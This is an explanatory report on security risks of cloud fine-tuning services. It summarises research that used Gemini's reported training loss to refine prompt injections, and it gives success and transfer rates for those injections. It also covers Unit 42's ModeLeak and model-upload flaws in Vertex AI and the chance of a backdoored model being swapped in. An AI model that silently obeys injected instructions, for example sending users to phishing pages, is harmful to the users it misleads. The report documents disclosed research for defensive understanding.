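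Many injections fail because the model doesn't follow the hidden instruction or warns the user about it. An attacker can strengthen an injection by adding words or symbols around it and changing them bit by bit, but needs a way to tell whether each change helped. The most useful measure is the probability of the model giving the answer the attacker wants. Some providers have made these attacks harder by no longer reporting such probabilities, or by reporting only a few.

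In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) found that Google's fine-tuning service for Gemini revealed much of the same information. The service reported a figure called the loss, which falls as the model becomes more likely to give the desired answers. Honest customers need it to see whether their training is working. An attacker can use it to learn whether a change has brought the model closer to obeying the injection. The attacker wants only the loss figures, not the tuned model.

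The team tested the idea on 40 injections from PurpleLlama, Meta's public collection of security tests. In each test, the model had a task, such as summarising a web page, and the text it was working on contained an instruction to do something else. An injection counted as successful only if the model followed that instruction without mentioning it to the user. The improved injections succeeded 82.0% of the time against Gemini 1.0 Pro and 65.3% against Gemini 1.5 Flash.

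The training figures account for only part of that success. The original hand-written injections already worked 42.5% of the time against 1.0 Pro and 27.5% against 1.5 Flash. When the team ran the method with random numbers in place of the loss, the success rates were 61.3% and 43.8%. So the training figures added about 21 percentage points for each model. The rest of the improvement came from trying many random changes and keeping the best, which anyone with ordinary access to the model could do.

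Results also varied with the injected instruction. Instructions to send the user to a fake password-reset page worked only about 20% of the time against 1.0 Pro and 10% against 1.5 Flash. Labunets and colleagues suspect that Google had trained the models to resist phishing.

### Do the injections work on other models?

An attacker may not know which model a victim's assistant uses, so the team also tried injections made for one Gemini model on others. The table gives the success rates.

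| Made for | Tested on | Original injection | Improved using random numbers | Improved using training figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Flash | 29.5% | 45.0% | 56.0% |
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Pro | 33.5% | 53.0% | 63.5% |
| 1.0 Pro | 2.0 Flash | 45.5% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.0 Pro | 39.5% | 71.5% | 72.0% |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 31.5% | 55.5% | 60.5% |
| 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 48.0% | 85.5% | 89.0% |

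The improved injections also worked well on other models, but much of the advantage from using the training figures was lost. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the newest model, obeyed 89.0% of the injections made for 1.5 Flash using the training figures and 85.5% of those made using random numbers, a difference too small to mean much. Labunets and colleagues suggest that 2.0 Flash may be better at following instructions, including hidden ones. The training figures helped most, adding about 11 points, when the team tried injections made for 1.0 Pro on the two 1.5 models.

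Google had reported much lower success rates for attacks on 1.5 Flash. Its automated attacks, which used 15 million queries and inside access, got the model to disclose sensitive information at most 9% of the time. But Google was looking for text that would work when added to any injection, which is harder than tailoring the text to one injection at a time.

### An ordinary-looking training job

Other companies that have built assistants on Gemini, and the people who use those assistants, are at risk even if they have nothing to do with fine-tuning. The natural target is an assistant that runs on the unmodified base model, because the training figures describe that model. The team didn't test the injections on other customers' tuned models, which might respond differently.

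The service's share of the harm is smaller than the headline rates suggest. If 1,000 people's assistants, all running on 1.5 Flash, each read one of these injections, about 653 would follow it. About 438 would do so even if the attacker had no training figures, so the service would account for roughly 215. The researchers attacked only their own test set-up and report no real victims.

Labunets and colleagues describe their training jobs as indistinguishable from ordinary ones. Testing the tuned model for safety wouldn't help the provider, because the tuned model doesn't do the damage. Deleting it or closing the customer's account wouldn't help either once the attacker has the injection. Scanning the training file might catch some well-known injections, but the team doesn't consider that a complete defence. Li and colleagues accordingly treat the attack as an information leak through the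 service, and distinguish it from attacks that corrupt a model with poisoned data.

The provider also loses some computing time. Improving a single injection took 90 training jobs, which ran for about 15 hours in total on 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on 1.5 Flash. Improving 40 injections on both models would therefore take around 3,000 hours. Google didn't charge for tuning at the time, so it bore the cost, while the researchers spent less than $10 on testing the results.

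Labunets and colleagues told Google about the problem on 18 November 2024. In early April 2025 Google restricted two of the training settings so that attackers "can no longer correlate the reported loss values to the individual inputs". This probably makes the attack much harder, but it also takes some control away from honest customers, who may need different settings for different data. For that reason, Labunets and colleagues doubt that such restrictions are a good general solution. They also found that the settings at some other providers did not rule out a similar attack, or had not until recently.

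Nobody can now repeat the experiment on the same service. According to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, the last model customers could tune there was retired in May 2025, though tuning continued on Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses, which is now part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* still lists loss among the figures customers can see for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The attack also depends on which settings a customer can change, so seeing the loss doesn't by itself make the attack possible.

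### ModeLeak and the upload flaw

Vertex AI customers keep their work in projects, each with its own files, models and permissions. In November 2024, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *ModeLeak*, which describes two flaws in Vertex AI itself that could expose a project's contents.

One flaw involved customers' own training code, which Vertex AI runs on Google's machines. The code ran with the rights of a Google service account, which were far broader than the job required. Someone whose only permission was to start a training job could therefore read, change or delete the files in the project's cloud storage and read its database tables. The researchers also got into some of Google's restricted software repositories, but couldn't determine how much was exposed.

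The other flaw let an attacker use a booby-trapped model to copy every other model deployed in the same Vertex AI project. The attacker could publish the model on a public website and wait for an engineer to download and deploy it. The copies included adapters, the small corrections to a base model that LoRA training produces. Google's console didn't let even the owner of a tuned language model export these files.

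Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle*, from June 2026, describes a flaw in how customers uploaded finished models to Google's Vertex AI. If a developer didn't choose a temporary storage location, Google's software picked one with a predictable name and didn't check who owned it. An attacker who had already claimed that name would receive the victim's model and have about 2.5 seconds to replace it before Vertex AI collected the file. When the victim deployed the model, the attacker's code would run on Google's machines.

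| Flaw | What the attacker needed | What the attacker could reach |
|---|---|---|
| ModeLeak: training code | Permission to start training jobs in the victim's project | That project's files and database tables, and some of Google's internal software |
| ModeLeak: booby-trapped model | A victim who deployed the attacker's model; the attacker didn't have to be a Google customer | Other models and adapters deployed from the same project |
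| Upload flaw | Any Google Cloud project, and the victim's project ID, which is often public | The uploaded model, the victim's other deployed models, the names of its datasets and tables, and Google's internal logs |

The ModeLeak flaw exposed models belonging to the same organisation as the project under attack, but it didn't give one Google customer access to another customer's models. In Unit 42's test, other teams in its own project had made the exposed models. A company with many departments sharing a project could still lose a lot this way.

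The upload flaw did cross that boundary. The attacker had to be a Google Cloud customer only in the loosest sense, and didn't need a password or any access to the victim's account. The attack worked only if the victim relied on the default storage location and that location didn't already exist in the region where the victim was working.

Google has fixed all three flaws. SC Media reported the fixes for ModeLeak, and neither SC Media nor Unit 42 mentions a real attack. Google fixed the upload flaw in two steps, on 31 March and 15 April 2026, before Unit 42 published its findings. The faulty code was in a package that developers install on their own computers, so anyone still using an affected version has to update it. According to The Hacker News, Unit 42 saw no sign that anyone had exploited the upload flaw.

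It was the second flaw of this kind in Vertex AI that year. In February 2026 Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* described predictable storage names in another feature, Vertex AI Experiments, which had allowed attackers to steal or poison other customers' models. Google had already fixed the flaw. An assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, included in the entry in GCVE (2026), a public database of security flaws, lists no exploitation.

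### Would this work through a plain fine-tuning service?

All the flaws Unit 42 reported depended on someone submitting code or a complete model to Vertex AI. Training code is a program, and some model files can also run commands when opened. A plain fine-tuning service accepts only examples and a few settings, and it doesn't need to run the examples as a program. If an example contains malicious code, the model may learn to write similar code, but the code in the example won't run on Google's machines during training.

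A hostile customer of a plain fine-tuning service therefore couldn't have used these methods through that service alone. Unit 42's two reports don't describe a bug in the software that reads the training file, though there might be one. Reinforcement fine-tuning could be riskier if the provider runs scoring code that the customer wrote.

A customer who has only ever uploaded examples can still be a victim, because the provider stores their tuned model. The adapters that Unit 42 copied came from tuned language models, and Unit 42 reached them through a different part of the platform. So the safety of a customer's tuned model depends on everything else that can reach the same storage, including services the customer has never used.

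Both reports concern Google's platform, so other providers may not have the same problems. A provider that offers only fine-tuning from examples has fewer entry points to defend. But customers can't inspect the provider's storage or permissions, so they mostly have to trust it.

### What a stolen or altered model could cost its owner

If an insurer tunes a model on ten years of claims decisions, a competitor that gets hold of the model might learn which claims the insurer tends to pay, or find personal details about policyholders. The experiment with the GPT-3 email tool showed that a tuned model can reproduce details from its owner's training file, even for a user who has never seen the file.

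How much a thief learns from a stolen adapter depends partly on whether they can run the model it was trained for. If the base model is open-weight, such as Llama, the thief can download it, add the adapter and query the result as often as they like. If the base model is closed, such as Gemini, the thief has only the adapter and can't run the tuned model on their own hardware. Unit 42 warns that attackers could replicate a customer's tuning, but this would be harder with a closed base model.

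The adapter might still reveal something by itself. *W2T* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict features of an adapter's training data from its weights alone, using adapters trained on data such as photographs of faces with particular features or text expressing particular emotions. Several methods did noticeably better than guessing. The weights also contained information about how well an adapter would perform, which could help a thief choose among several stolen models. But recognising a broad category is much easier than recovering a policyholder's name. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) also studies whether an adapter reveals what kind of data went into it, and notes that the answer matters for auditing as well as privacy. A provider could perhaps use the same technique to check what a suspicious customer had trained on.

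Unit 42 calls the contents of adapter files "highly sensitive, proprietary data". That will be true for some customers, such as the insurer, but an adapter that teaches a chatbot to be sarcastic probably isn't worth stealing.

An attacker who replaces a model could do more damage than one who copies it. The replacement file in Unit 42's demonstration was designed to steal credentials, but an attacker could also swap in a working model that contains a backdoor. The insurer would then be in much the same position as the owner of a poisoned model, even though its own training data was clean. Policyholders who relied on the model's answers could also lose money, and would reasonably blame the insurer.

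Customers can reduce some of these risks. Unit 42 advises them to test new models in a separate environment from their live products, and to let very few people deploy models in a sensitive project. These steps would have limited the damage from ModeLeak but wouldn't have stopped the upload flaw, which required the victim only to accept a default setting.

The provider's infrastructure is also at risk. Unit 42 reached service accounts, internal software and logs that belonged to Google. An attacker could use these to plan further attacks, and every customer depends on Google to keep them secure. Customers can also be harmed when the platform has no flaw, as happened to the companies whose keys were stolen in the Storm-2139 case.

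### Why NIST leaves out the platform

NIST's taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems are also vulnerable to more conventional attacks, including attacks on the platforms that run them, but leave these to "traditional cybersecurity taxonomies". The taxonomy therefore excludes most of the flaws that Unit 42 found, but it includes prompt injection, the kind of attack that Labunets and colleagues improved.

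This division of the work is sensible because the upload flaw had nothing to do with how a model learns. The same mistake in a photo-storage service would have exposed users' photos, and the fix would also have been to check who owned the storage. Security engineers already have names and methods for such problems and can fix them without knowing anything about training a model.

NIST's division is a poor guide to who gets hurt. Vassilev and colleagues include model extraction, in which an attacker works out a model's details by sending it questions. If the attacker instead copies the model file from badly protected storage, the theft belongs in a conventional taxonomy, although the owner has lost the same thing and probably more of it. A list of victims based on this division would include the insurer in the first case but not the second.

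Leaving out the platform would also exclude most of the harm that one customer of a provider can do to another. Fine-tuning leaves everyone else's models unchanged, so other customers are exposed mainly through what they share with the attacker, namely the base model and the machines, storage and permissions around it. All of these except the base model are part of the platform.

A fault in the platform can harm customers without any attacker. On 23 September 2025 Google discovered that Vertex AI had been sending some answers to the wrong recipients. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, a fault in the handling of web requests could cause the answer to one request to be sent in reply to a later one. The fault affected models from other companies, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, and some models that customers had deployed themselves, but not Gemini. Google had fixed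 it everywhere by 28 September. The bulletin describes the number of misdirected answers as limited but gives no figure, so it is hard to know how much confidential information reached the wrong people.
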